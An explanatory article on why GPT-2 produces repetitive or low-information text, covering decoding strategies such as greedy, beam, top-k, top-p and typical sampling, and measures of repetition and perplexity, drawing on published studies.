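# Repetitive and low-information text from GPT-2, and what removes it

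## How GPT-2 produces text

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. OpenAI released it in stages during 2019. It can produce paragraphs that pass for human prose, but it has two well-known faults. Its output often falls into a loop, repeating the same phrase or sentence until the text reaches its length limit. Even without a loop, the text may be fluent but add very little, relying on generic words, restatement and phrases copied from earlier. Researchers use the word *degeneration* for repetitive, bland or incoherent output from a model that predicts human text well.

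Far more capable models have replaced GPT-2 in everyday use, but researchers still often study it because OpenAI published its weights, the learned numbers that determine its predictions. This lets anyone rerun a 2019 experiment on the same model. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, which hosts the smallest version, showed about 10.1 million downloads for one month in mid-2026.

### The model and its training

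In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four sizes of GPT-2 with the same data and general design.

| Version | Parameters (weights) | Label in the 2019 paper | Layers | Release of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 124 million | 117M | 12 | February 2019 |
| Medium | 355 million | 345M | 24 | May 2019 |
| Large | 774 million | 762M | 36 | August 2019 |
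| XL | 1.5 billion | 1542M | 48 | November 2019 |

The labels "117M" and "124M" refer to the same model, because OpenAI's first parameter counts were wrong, as it later explained in the notes to its code. Radford and colleagues reserve the name GPT-2 for the largest version, while later authors apply it to all four, so a result about "GPT-2" may concern a model with a twelfth of the largest version's parameters. OpenAI staggered the release because it feared misuse, and one factor it weighed in May 2019 was how easily each size produced coherent text. When it published the largest version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a survey by partners at Cornell University, in which people rated the credibility of that version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI said this small difference had made it more inclined to publish.

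The training text, WebText, consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford and colleagues kept only links with at least 3 karma (Reddit's tally of votes), which they took as a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. After they removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, slightly more than 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 GB.

GPT-2 reads and writes text as tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Common words are single tokens, while rare words break into smaller pieces, down to single bytes if necessary, so the model can handle any string. It can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once, so the earliest part of a longer text has to drop out.

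Training had a single objective. At every position in a document the model assigned a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Likelihood training raises this product of token probabilities for human text by minimising the average of −log p over the correct tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the procedure always supplies the true preceding text at each step, rather than the model's own guesses. The objective therefore doesn't score passages that the model has generated by itself.

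GPT-2 also received no training to follow instructions. It treats the prompt, the text a user supplies, as the opening of a document and produces a plausible continuation. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. To get summaries, Radford and colleagues placed "TL;DR:" after news articles, because writers on the web use that label to introduce a short version. Without the label, the average score for word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0.

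### From scores to a token

At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

In an invented example, the prompt is "The dog ran to the" and there are only five possible next tokens, with logits of 2.08 for "door", 1.79 for "park", 1.10 for "car", 0.69 for "sea" and 0 for "moon". The exponentials of these logits are roughly 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 20. Dividing each by 20 gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

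A rule separate from the network, called the decoding strategy, then picks one token from the distribution. The program appends that token to the text, the network computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the output reaches a set length. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones while it remains within the 1,024-token limit, so a phrase that has appeared twice by accident influences what the model predicts next.

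### The standard decoding strategies

**Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token, here "door". It involves no chance, and the same prompt yields the same text every time.

Greedy decoding can miss more probable text because it cannot revise an earlier choice. For example, it chooses "door" (probability 0.40) over "park" (0.30). If the most likely token after "door" has a probability of 0.3 and the most likely after "park" has 0.6, greedy decoding produces a two-token continuation with a probability of 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12, although the one starting with "park" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. **Beam search** can find the more probable continuation. It extends several partial texts with every possible token, ranks the results by total log probability and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is called the width, and a width of two would have been enough to keep "park"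 after the first step. A lecture at the University of Toronto (2026) gives 5 to 10 as the usual width. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token continuations, so an exhaustive search is impractical. Beam search therefore returns the most probable text it has found, which may not be the most probable text possible.

**Sampling** draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "door" comes up two times in five and "moon" one time in twenty. The risk of drawing an odd token accumulates over a passage. If it were 5% at every step, a passage of twenty tokens would have a 64% chance of containing at least one. In GPT-2's real vocabulary, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens make up the low-probability tail of the distribution. Each is very improbable, but together they come up often enough to derail a text. The remaining strategies all reduce the chance of drawing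 from this tail.

**Temperature** reshapes the distribution before the draw. The program divides every logit by a number T and then applies the softmax:

p(token) = exp(logit / T) ÷ the sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

Setting T below 1 widens the gaps between the scores and favours the highest-scoring tokens, while setting it above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At T = 0.1, "door" would have a probability of about 0.95, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At any T above zero, every token keeps a nonzero probability.

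**Top-k sampling** keeps only the k most probable tokens. It sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, only "door" and "park" remain, with probabilities 0.40/0.70 ≈ 0.57 and 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43.

**Top-p sampling**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. With p = 0.9 in the example, the first three tokens add up to only 0.85, so the set also includes "sea", which brings the total to 0.95. The program then divides each probability in the set by 0.95.

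| Rule | door | park | car | sea | moon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.316 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.184 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0 |

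Beam search has no row because it ranks whole continuations and does not assign chances to single tokens.

Top-p adjusts the number of candidate tokens to the shape of the distribution, while top-k keeps it fixed. Holtzman and colleagues point out that some contexts have hundreds of reasonable next tokens and others only one or two, so a fixed k suits only some of them. If "door" had a probability of 0.92, top-p with p = 0.9 would keep only that token and always select it, whereas top-k with k = 2 would still allow a second candidate.

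When these settings are combined, programs commonly apply the temperature first and then remove the least likely tokens, so temperature affects how many tokens top-p keeps. In the example, p = 0.9 keeps four tokens at temperature 1, three at 0.5 and all five at 2. Top-k keeps the same number at every temperature. A full description of a top-p setting therefore includes both p and the temperature.

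### Base and fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which prompts and decoding strategies do not. It trains a copy of the base model, GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, further on a smaller body of text or on people's judgements of its output. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, gives the example of a copy trained on Amazon reviews, which could then write reviews to match a chosen star rating and product category. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training for present-day chat models: predicting web text, then learning from instructions paired with good responses, then learning from pairs of responses of which people have preferred one. The base GPT-2 went through only the first. A fine-tuned copy still produces a distribution over the same kind of vocabulary at each step and still needs a decoding strategy, so any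 comparison with the base model has to use the same decoding for both.

### The samples OpenAI published

In its February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI listed "repetitive text" first among the failures it had observed, before factual absurdities (fires burning under water) and sudden changes of topic. It said that getting a good sample took a few tries. It also reported that about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects that WebText covers heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but that the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. The announcement gives no count of how often the text repeated itself and no method for the figure of one half, so that figure is best read as the developers' working impression.

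The sample that made GPT-2 famous keeps to its subject and does not loop. Its prompt, two sentences written by a person, reports that scientists have found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with nine paragraphs in the style of a news article, in which a biologist named Jorge Pérez explores the unicorns' valley and gives opinions on their origins. The article does contain slips, such as giving the unicorns a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next.

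Radford and colleagues state in the caption that they chose the sample as the best of ten and used top-k sampling with k = 40. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the announcement that it had chosen its showcase samples by hand, though it thought them "not too unrepresentative". The sample shows what the largest model could produce in the best of ten attempts, but not how good the other nine were.

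Holtzman and colleagues later gave the same prompt to GPT-2 Large and decoded with beam search, using a width of 32. Within a sentence the text reached the name of the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, which it repeated to the end of the sample. The same prompt can therefore lead to a coherent article or a loop, although this is not a controlled comparison, because GPT-2 Large was smaller than the model that produced the unicorn article, and that article was chosen from ten samples.

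OpenAI's researchers had evidently noticed that the decoding method affects repetition. For summaries, they chose top-k sampling with k = 2 over greedy decoding, partly because it "reduces repetition". They kept greedy decoding for translation, and one of their published French translations, of a remark about hernia surgery, ends "j'ai réussi, j'ai réussi" ("I succeeded, I succeeded"). French was a hard test, though, because WebText contained only about 10 MB of it.

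From the beginning, OpenAI published less selectively chosen samples alongside its code, generated at temperature 1 with no truncation, at temperature 0.7, and with top-k at 40. In May 2019 it added about 250,000 outputs for each model and setting. The paper's appendix also contains unselected continuations by the largest model, with k = 40. One continues a guide to the arcade game Pac-Man. It never loops, but "safe house" appears eight times in 256 tokens, and one sentence amounts to saying that a ghost will not try to leave the house unless it is already inside.

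## Recognising and counting repetition

Repetition in generated text can be a single word repeated until the length limit, a paragraph that makes the same point again in new words, or something in between. Most of these forms have a measure that detects them, but no single measure detects them all. A count of loops, for example, would miss the repetition in the Pac-Man sample.

### The forms of repetition

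The simplest form of repetition is a repeated word. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, gave GPT-2 the opening of a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages. Under greedy decoding, the model named a few more languages and then wrote "Portuguese" until the sample ended. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.3, it repeated a phrase instead, alternating endlessly between "Spanish" and "Portuguese".

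GPT-2 can also repeat whole sentences. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, Nguyen (2021) prompted GPT-2 Small with a sentence about COVID-19 and used beam search. The output consisted almost entirely of the line "The coronavirus is the most common coronavirus in the United States".

Sometimes GPT-2 repeats itself with one word changed each time, which Welleck and colleagues call structural repetition. Given half a sentence about a crustacean's legs, GPT-2 wrote that the first pair carries a "long-range laser cannon", then wrote the same of the second, third and fourth pairs.

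In a list, the numbering can continue while the model repeats the same entry. The clearest example comes from a model much newer than GPT-2. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

A passage can also repeat the same claim with small changes of wording. Holtzman and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Large with a news sentence about stranded whales, and beam search produced two sentences that together state four times that strandings had risen by more than 50 per cent. Lazaridis and colleagues describe a longer case in the larger Gemma models, which reworded one uncertain fact for thousands of tokens without settling it.

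### Counting repeats within a text

Most measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. *Seq-rep-n*, which Welleck and colleagues use, is the remainder:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams)

On the same text and with the same n, the two carry identical information.

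Suppose a model writes "the dog ran home the dog ran home the dog ran home", where each word is one token. The text has 12 tokens but only 4 different ones, so distinct-1 is 4/12, or 0.33. It contains nine 4-grams. The first four ("the dog ran home", "dog ran home the", "ran home the dog" and "home the dog ran") are new, and the other five repeat them, so seq-rep-4 is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. Seq-rep-4 can never reach 1, because the first appearance of each n-gram counts as new.

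Distinct-1 falls as any text gets longer, because words such as "the" and "of" recur. Sequences of four tokens recur far less often in ordinary prose, so seq-rep-4 is the better sign of a fault.

Another approach is to count the share of outputs that end in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues count an output if a phrase of at least two tokens occurs three or more times in a row at its end. This was true of 0.28% of their human texts and 74% of the texts GPT-2 Large produced by greedy decoding. The figure is easy to interpret, but it leaves out loops that stop before the output ends and long repeated passages that reach the length limit before a third copy is complete.

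In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) measure repetition by the *suffix-extension rate*, the share of generation steps at which the new token follows a span that appeared earlier with the same token after it. The span must have at least a chosen length. With a minimum of four tokens, the last four tokens of the dog example qualify, giving 4/12 or 0.33. The ninth token, for instance, is "the", which also followed the earlier "the dog ran home". The rate includes copying from the prompt, unlike seq-rep-n, which Welleck and colleagues compute on the continuation alone. In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the suffix-extension rate ranked methods of preventing loops in the same order as a count of repeated n-grams.

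The table applies the measures to invented texts of 100 tokens. It assumes that no token recurs within a single copy of a sentence or paragraph, that the prompt shares no tokens with the text, and that each list number and each "Volans" is one token.

| Text | Distinct-1 | Seq-rep-4 | Suffix-extension rate, length 4 | Ends in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 4-token sentence, 25 times | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.92 | Yes |
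| A 20-token sentence, 5 times | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.76 | Yes |
| A 40-token paragraph, two and a half times | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.56 | No |
| 50 new tokens, then a 10-token sentence 5 times | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 50 numbered entries, all "Volans" | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | No |

The collapsed list gets a perfect score on three of the four measures because its changing numbers make every 4-gram new. Lazaridis and colleagues avoid this by removing the list markers before they compare lines. None of the four measures would detect a paragraph that restates the same point in entirely new words. Detecting that would require a reader or a measure of meaning.

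### How much the models of 2019 repeated

Welleck and colleagues took their main measurements on a model they trained themselves, not on GPT-2. It was a 16-layer Transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2, trained on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it the first 50 words of a passage and had it write 100 more. Under greedy decoding, an average of 43% of the n-grams in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in the human text.

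They also ran GPT-2 Medium on the same articles and found a seq-rep-4 of 0.506 with greedy decoding, again compared with about 0.005 for human text. GPT-2 was therefore at least as repetitive as their own model, although the comparison is not exact because GPT-2's continuations were 100 of its own tokens long, which is fewer than 100 words.

An average repetition of 43% could come from uniformly monotonous texts or from a mixture of endless loops and clean prose, so a report should also include the share of outputs that loop. Among the printed samples from the paper's own model, one that repeats "We're going to crash" has a seq-rep-4 of 0.787. A basketball biography has only 0.277, though it lists one honour after another in nearly identical sentences.

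A separate test shows that the model leans towards repetition even before it has written anything. Welleck and colleagues fed human text to their Transformer and recorded its most probable next word at each position. That word had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human author used. Reusing a word is often correct, so they also counted only the reused words that differed from the author's choice, which made up 35% of all predictions on their test articles.

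### The effect of text length

The longer a loop runs, the worse its score. If a 20-token sentence repeats to the end of a text, seq-rep-4 is 0.79 at 100 tokens and 0.90 at 200, although the model failed at the same point in both. A very short text can't repeat much, and *RangeSWA* (2026), a study of longer outputs from another kind of language model, gives any text under four words a repetition score of zero.

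Holtzman and colleagues found fewer loops as they widened the beam in beam search, but they attribute most of the fall to shorter outputs. At widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 Large and XL tended to stop immediately after the prompt, and an empty text contains no loops. Comparisons are safest between continuations of equal length, like the 100-token ones that Welleck and colleagues used. If the model can end its own output, the score is best reported with the average length.

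### Legitimate repetition

People repeat themselves on purpose. A report uses the same name throughout, a song repeats its refrain, and a table has the same label in many rows. The usual way to allow for this is to measure how much repetition human text of the same kind contains and treat only repetition above that level as a fault.

*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies a generated text as repetitive if its share of repeated 4-grams exceeds 1.92%. This threshold is the 95th percentile for a set of BBC news articles, so about 5% of those articles would also count as repetitive.

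A threshold set on news text would not suit lyrics. A 200-token song in which a 30-token chorus appears three times between different verses would have a seq-rep-4 of about 0.27, almost the same as that of the faulty basketball biography. After the chorus, the song moves on to a new verse, while a loop normally continues to the length limit, which is why Holtzman and colleagues look only at the end of the text. Their rule would still misjudge a song that ends with the same line three times in a row.

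To handle labels and layout, Weidmann and colleagues stop searching for a match at certain tokens, such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks. A speaker's name that recurs in a script then counts as a short match at most. They also test prompts that call for repetition, including refrains, recurring names and exact copying, to see whether a method for preventing loops damages text that should repeat.

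Lazaridis and colleagues built a detector that flags a text if a span of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end, or if four consecutive lines are identical after numbering is removed. They compared it with human judgements on 81 outputs. Of the 41 texts it flagged, 36 were repetitive. It missed 8 of the 44 repetitive texts, mostly because the repeated blocks were too long or varied slightly. Some cases were doubtful even with written definitions, and the human reviewers who used them at first agreed on only 69 of the 81 outputs.

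### Comparing whole collections of text

A model can avoid repeating itself within each text and still write nearly the same text every time. *Self-BLEU* measures this similarity between outputs. BLEU is a score from machine translation that counts the n-grams a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the outputs, with all the other outputs as each one's references, so a high value means the outputs resemble each other.

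Nguyen's experiment shows why repetition needs its own measure. Nguyen fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 Small on the Harry Potter novels, one with ordinary likelihood training and one with an added penalty on repeats, then generated text from both with greedy decoding.

| Text | Seq-rep-4 | Self-BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.584 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on repeats | 0.004 | 0.78 |
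| The novels themselves | 0.007 | not given |

The penalty brought seq-rep-4 below the level of the novels, but the outputs became more alike. The stories drifted towards the Ministry of Magic and getting back to Hogwarts, whatever the prompt. Seq-rep-4 does not measure this similarity between outputs. Self-BLEU does, but it can miss repetition within them, since outputs that each loop on a different sentence may share few n-grams. Self-BLEU also depends on how many texts are compared. Nguyen used 500, while Holtzman and colleagues compared each of 1,000 texts with 4,999 others, so the values from the two studies are not directly comparable.

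*MAUVE* compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. It uses a language model, often GPT-2, to turn each text into a list of numbers, then estimates how far the two collections overlap. A score near 1 means a close match. Loops lower the score, but so does any other difference from the reference texts, and the score does not show which texts lowered it. Weidmann and colleagues compared generated dialogue, stories and formatted lists with Wikipedia articles, and the best method scored only 0.095. They advise using the scores only to rank the methods.

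### Why perplexity misleads

Perplexity has two uses that are easy to confuse. It can measure how well a model predicts human text, or how predictable generated text is to the model scoring it. Some researchers have taken low perplexity on generated text as a sign of quality.

A model's perplexity on test text reveals little about how much its output repeats. Welleck and colleagues compared their Transformer with a copy they had trained further to avoid repetition. On the same test articles, perplexity was 25.64 for the original and 25.42 for the copy, but seq-rep-4 under greedy decoding fell from 0.442 to 0.137.

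The second use gives repetitive text better scores. A repeated sentence is easy to predict after a few copies, so each additional copy adds tokens with almost no surprisal and lowers the average. If 100 tokens of good prose have a perplexity of 12 and the next 100 are a loop with a perplexity of 1.05, the whole text has a perplexity of about 3.5. Holtzman and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Large, which assigned a perplexity of 12.38 to human text and 1.50 to text from greedy decoding. Those figures correspond to typical token probabilities of about 8% and 67%.

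In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how repetition affects perplexity. They took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, added 12 copies of each passage's last ten tokens, and scored the results with GPT-2 Large. The average perplexity fell from 411.99 to 4.84. A few extreme values, mostly from short passages, inflate the first average, so the size of the drop is less informative than the fact that perplexity fell for every passage. Part of the fall may come from the added length, since the study also found that longer texts tend to have lower perplexity.

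Perplexity can fail to flag repetition even when a stronger model computes it. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer and larger than any GPT-2 model, and still found low perplexity for incoherent, highly repetitive answers.

The flaw still matters in 2026 because GPT-2 Large is a standard model for scoring text from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text from random noise instead of writing it one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large's perplexity scores improved as the texts from one family of these models became more repetitive. When they reduced the average share of repeated 4-grams in one model's texts from 7.28% to 4.48%, the perplexity got worse, although a grammar score hardly changed.

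Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, give the mathematical reason. Let G be the distribution of texts that a generator produces and R the distribution of the model that scores them. The expected surprisal of a whole text is then

H(G) + D(G‖R)

H(G), the entropy of G, measures how varied the outputs are, and D(G‖R) measures how far G departs from R. Their sum falls if the generator comes closer to the scoring model, but also if its outputs become less varied. It is lowest when the generator always returns the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. Beam search on GPT-2 tries to find that text.

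Holtzman and colleagues recommend aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest value. This rules out obvious loops, but poor text can still match human perplexity. Franca and Tong built a generator that lists the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency and then starts again. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6 under GPT-2 Large, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than the 20.7 of a trained diffusion model. It also scored as more varied than human writing on the usual safeguard, a measure of how evenly a text spreads over its vocabulary. Its MAUVE score of 0.004 did expose it, and a count of repeated 4-grams would too once the text ran well past the first 400 tokens. For this reason, *RangeSWA* reports perplexity, vocabulary spread and repeated 4-grams together.

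## Recognising text that says little

A text can do well on every measure of repetition and still tell the reader almost nothing. It may restate the prompt, make only remarks that would fit any subject, or stop before it has made a point. Such text is usually easy to predict, and a language model can measure how predictable it is.

### Surprisal and information

The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. After "The dog ran to the" in the earlier example, "door" (probability 0.40) has a surprisal of 1.3 bits and "moon" (0.05) has 4.3. A reader who had already guessed "door" learns little from seeing it.

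The surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, and it equals the sum of the surprisals of the text's tokens. The most probable text therefore carries the least information in this sense, and greedy decoding and beam search both steer towards it.

Text that loops carries little information, but text without loops can also be too predictable. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexities with GPT-2 Large that convert to 3.6 bits per token for human text and 0.6 for greedy decoding. Top-k sampling with k = 40 produced 2.8 bits per token, about a quarter less than human text, although fewer than 1% of its outputs ended in a loop.

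A text can have high surprisal and still say little, because surprisal measures only how hard the text is to predict. Text produced by plain sampling from GPT-2 Large averaged 4.5 bits per token, more than human text, because of the odd tokens it included.

### When the most probable output is empty

Each added token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so longer texts tend to be less probable. Suppose the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.0005 straight after the prompt. A sentence of seven tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 0.0002, so the empty continuation is more probable.

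This is probably why GPT-2 Large and XL stopped immediately when Holtzman and colleagues used beam widths of 64 or more. A narrow beam discards the empty continuation at the first step because many other tokens are more probable than the end-of-text token, but a wide beam can keep it until all the longer candidates have become less probable.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search for the most probable text, which beam search can miss. Their method abandons a partial text once its probability falls below that of the best complete text found so far, since adding tokens can only lower its probability. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on five-sentence stories, gave it the first four sentences of each test story and searched for the most probable fifth. For 28.71% of 1,571 stories, the most probable ending was empty.

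The researchers then searched for the most probable ending of a given length. In one story, Sarah loves the night sky. Her father buys her a telescope, she is ecstatic, and she goes out every night to use it.

| Length in tokens | Most probable ending | Probability per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | (empty) | 4.1 |
| 6 | Sarah never looked back. | 3.5 |
| 7 | Sarah loved her new telescope. | 1.9 |
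| 8 | Now, Sarah is an astronomer. | 0.8 |
| 12 | Sarah was amazed by the beauty of the night sky. | 1.4 |

All 30 fixed-length endings listed for randomly chosen stories are grammatical and relevant, and none is repetitive. But the search stopped at 12 tokens, so it does not show whether the most probable paragraph of a given length would repeat itself. A sensible ending can also say little. "Sarah loved her new telescope" adds nothing to a story that has already called her ecstatic, but the human author wrote exactly the same sentence.

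Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model could have a faulty text as its most probable output. There can be so many good texts that each one is extremely improbable, while a few identical faulty examples in the training data concentrate their probability on one output. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations and the faulty examples take ten forms, the faulty forms become the most probable only if they make up more than a third of the data. For a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts, a share of about 8 in 10^30 is enough.

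They suspect that the empty story endings occur because fine-tuning had not fully replaced the base model's predictions of where a document ends. They do not blame the training data, because the stories are much cleaner than typical translation data. Larger models have the same fault. The most probable response from LLaMA 7B, a 2023 base model with about 20 times as many parameters, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions.

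### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how people rate text at different levels of probability. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 words of documents from its test set and had it write 30 more tokens. Paid online raters then graded 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The ratings rose with log-probability until about −58 (about 2.8 bits per token), then fell, a decline they named the *likelihood trap*. The position of the peak is approximate because each point on their graph averages only five texts.

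Their paper prints three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu:

| Continuation | Log-probability | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garbled names and strings of letters | −229 | 11.0 |
| A plausible further complaint | −86 | 4.1 |
| A few words, then the prompt again | −23 | 1.1 |

None of the three texts repeats a run of four words, so seq-rep-4 would not detect that the last one only copies its prompt. Average surprisal clearly separates that text from the plausible complaint.

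Plain sampling rarely produces texts above the cutoff, because they account for less than 0.5% of the total probability. Methods that search for probable text are more likely to produce them. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampler that favoured texts with high overall probability but rejected any above the cutoff. Raters still preferred the output of temperature, top-k and top-p sampling.

Total probability was a poor guide to quality in another comparison too. Raters preferred text sampled at temperature 0.7 to plain samples with the same total probability, possibly because a plain sample can reach that total by combining a bizarre token with a run of obvious ones.

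### Grice's argument

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people do not write the most probable text because they avoid stating the obvious. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that speakers follow maxims, including one to give enough information but not too much. Making every word as predictable as possible would therefore produce text that nobody would write. The researchers observed that human text seldom stays highly probable for several tokens in a row. In one of their examples, beam search repeats a promise to give an overview of computer vision, while the human text, a review of computer power supplies, lists model names and wattages. The researchers concluded that larger models with the same training objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

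However, human text would rarely be the most probable text even if writers did not mind stating the obvious. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet most people would be surprised to see it. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable, but there are more than 10^28 such sequences, so getting 60 heads is far more likely than getting 100.

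*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people avoid redundancy. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" doesn't need to add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second. If writers always avoided such additions, a model trained on their text should assign entailed sentences a low probability. The study scored sentence pairs with GPT-2 and several later families of models. On four general collections of pairs, entailed sentences tended to be more probable than non-entailed ones, and this pattern was clearer in models that predicted text better. The original prediction held mainly for narrower cases, such as sentences built on "and" or "or".

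They also looked for redundancy in human writing. The share of sentences that followed from the five before them ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia (about one in 400) to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. By their reasoning, a writer who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. People do occasionally state the obvious, sometimes as part of an explanation. Grice's maxim describes a tendency in human writing, and a model that learns from human text will also learn the exceptions.

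### Locally typical sampling

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues make a more precise claim about human text. They propose that each word has a surprisal close to the expected surprisal at that point, which is the entropy of the distribution over possible next tokens:

H = −(sum of p(token) × log p(token) over all tokens)

Locally typical sampling is a decoding strategy based on this claim. It ranks tokens by how far their surprisal is from H, keeps the closest until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold τ, and samples from those.

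In the dog example, H is 2.0 bits. The token closest to H is "park" at 1.7 bits, followed by "door" at 1.3 and "car" at 2.7. With τ = 0.9, the method keeps the same four tokens as top-p sampling with p = 0.9. With τ = 0.2, it keeps only "park" and discards "door", the most probable token.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that a sampler should not remove a high-probability token, because it is almost certainly one that people use in that position. They also criticise typical and top-p sampling for removing too many tokens when one token has most of the probability. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 permits no other surname.

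To support their claim that people avoid both extremes of surprisal, Meister and colleagues measured the gap between each token's surprisal and the entropy at that position in human text from three tasks. The gaps clustered around zero. An average near zero is weak evidence, though, because entropy is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from the model, so any model whose probabilities match human usage well would give that result. A tight cluster would be better evidence, but only if tokens drawn at random from the model formed a looser one.

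Ratings of whole texts give the idea more support. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on stories and had people rate the output of several decoding strategies for fluency and naturalness. Texts whose total surprisal fell within one standard deviation of the model's entropy received higher ratings on average than texts outside that range. The worst-rated stories tended to fall far below the range. But some of those low ratings may reflect loops, since the comparison included greedy decoding and beam search.

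Typical sampling was hard to distinguish from other decoding strategies. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on stories and asked people to rate its output from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and interest. The Zipf coefficient in the table measures how steeply word frequency falls from common to rare words, and a higher value means the text relies more on common words.

| Stories | Average rating | MAUVE | Zipf coefficient |
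| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 4.12 | not given | 1.09 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| Plain sampling | 4.13 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

Each rating has a standard error of 0.02, so the ratings barely distinguish the methods from each other or from human writers. The setting with the highest rating also had the lowest MAUVE score, meaning its stories as a collection were the least similar to human ones. Typical sampling reused recent tokens less than top-k did, but not less than top-p with p = 0.95. Its more distinctive advantage was that its repetition stayed near the human level for most values of τ, whereas repetition under top-k and top-p varied more with k and p.

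### A smaller vocabulary

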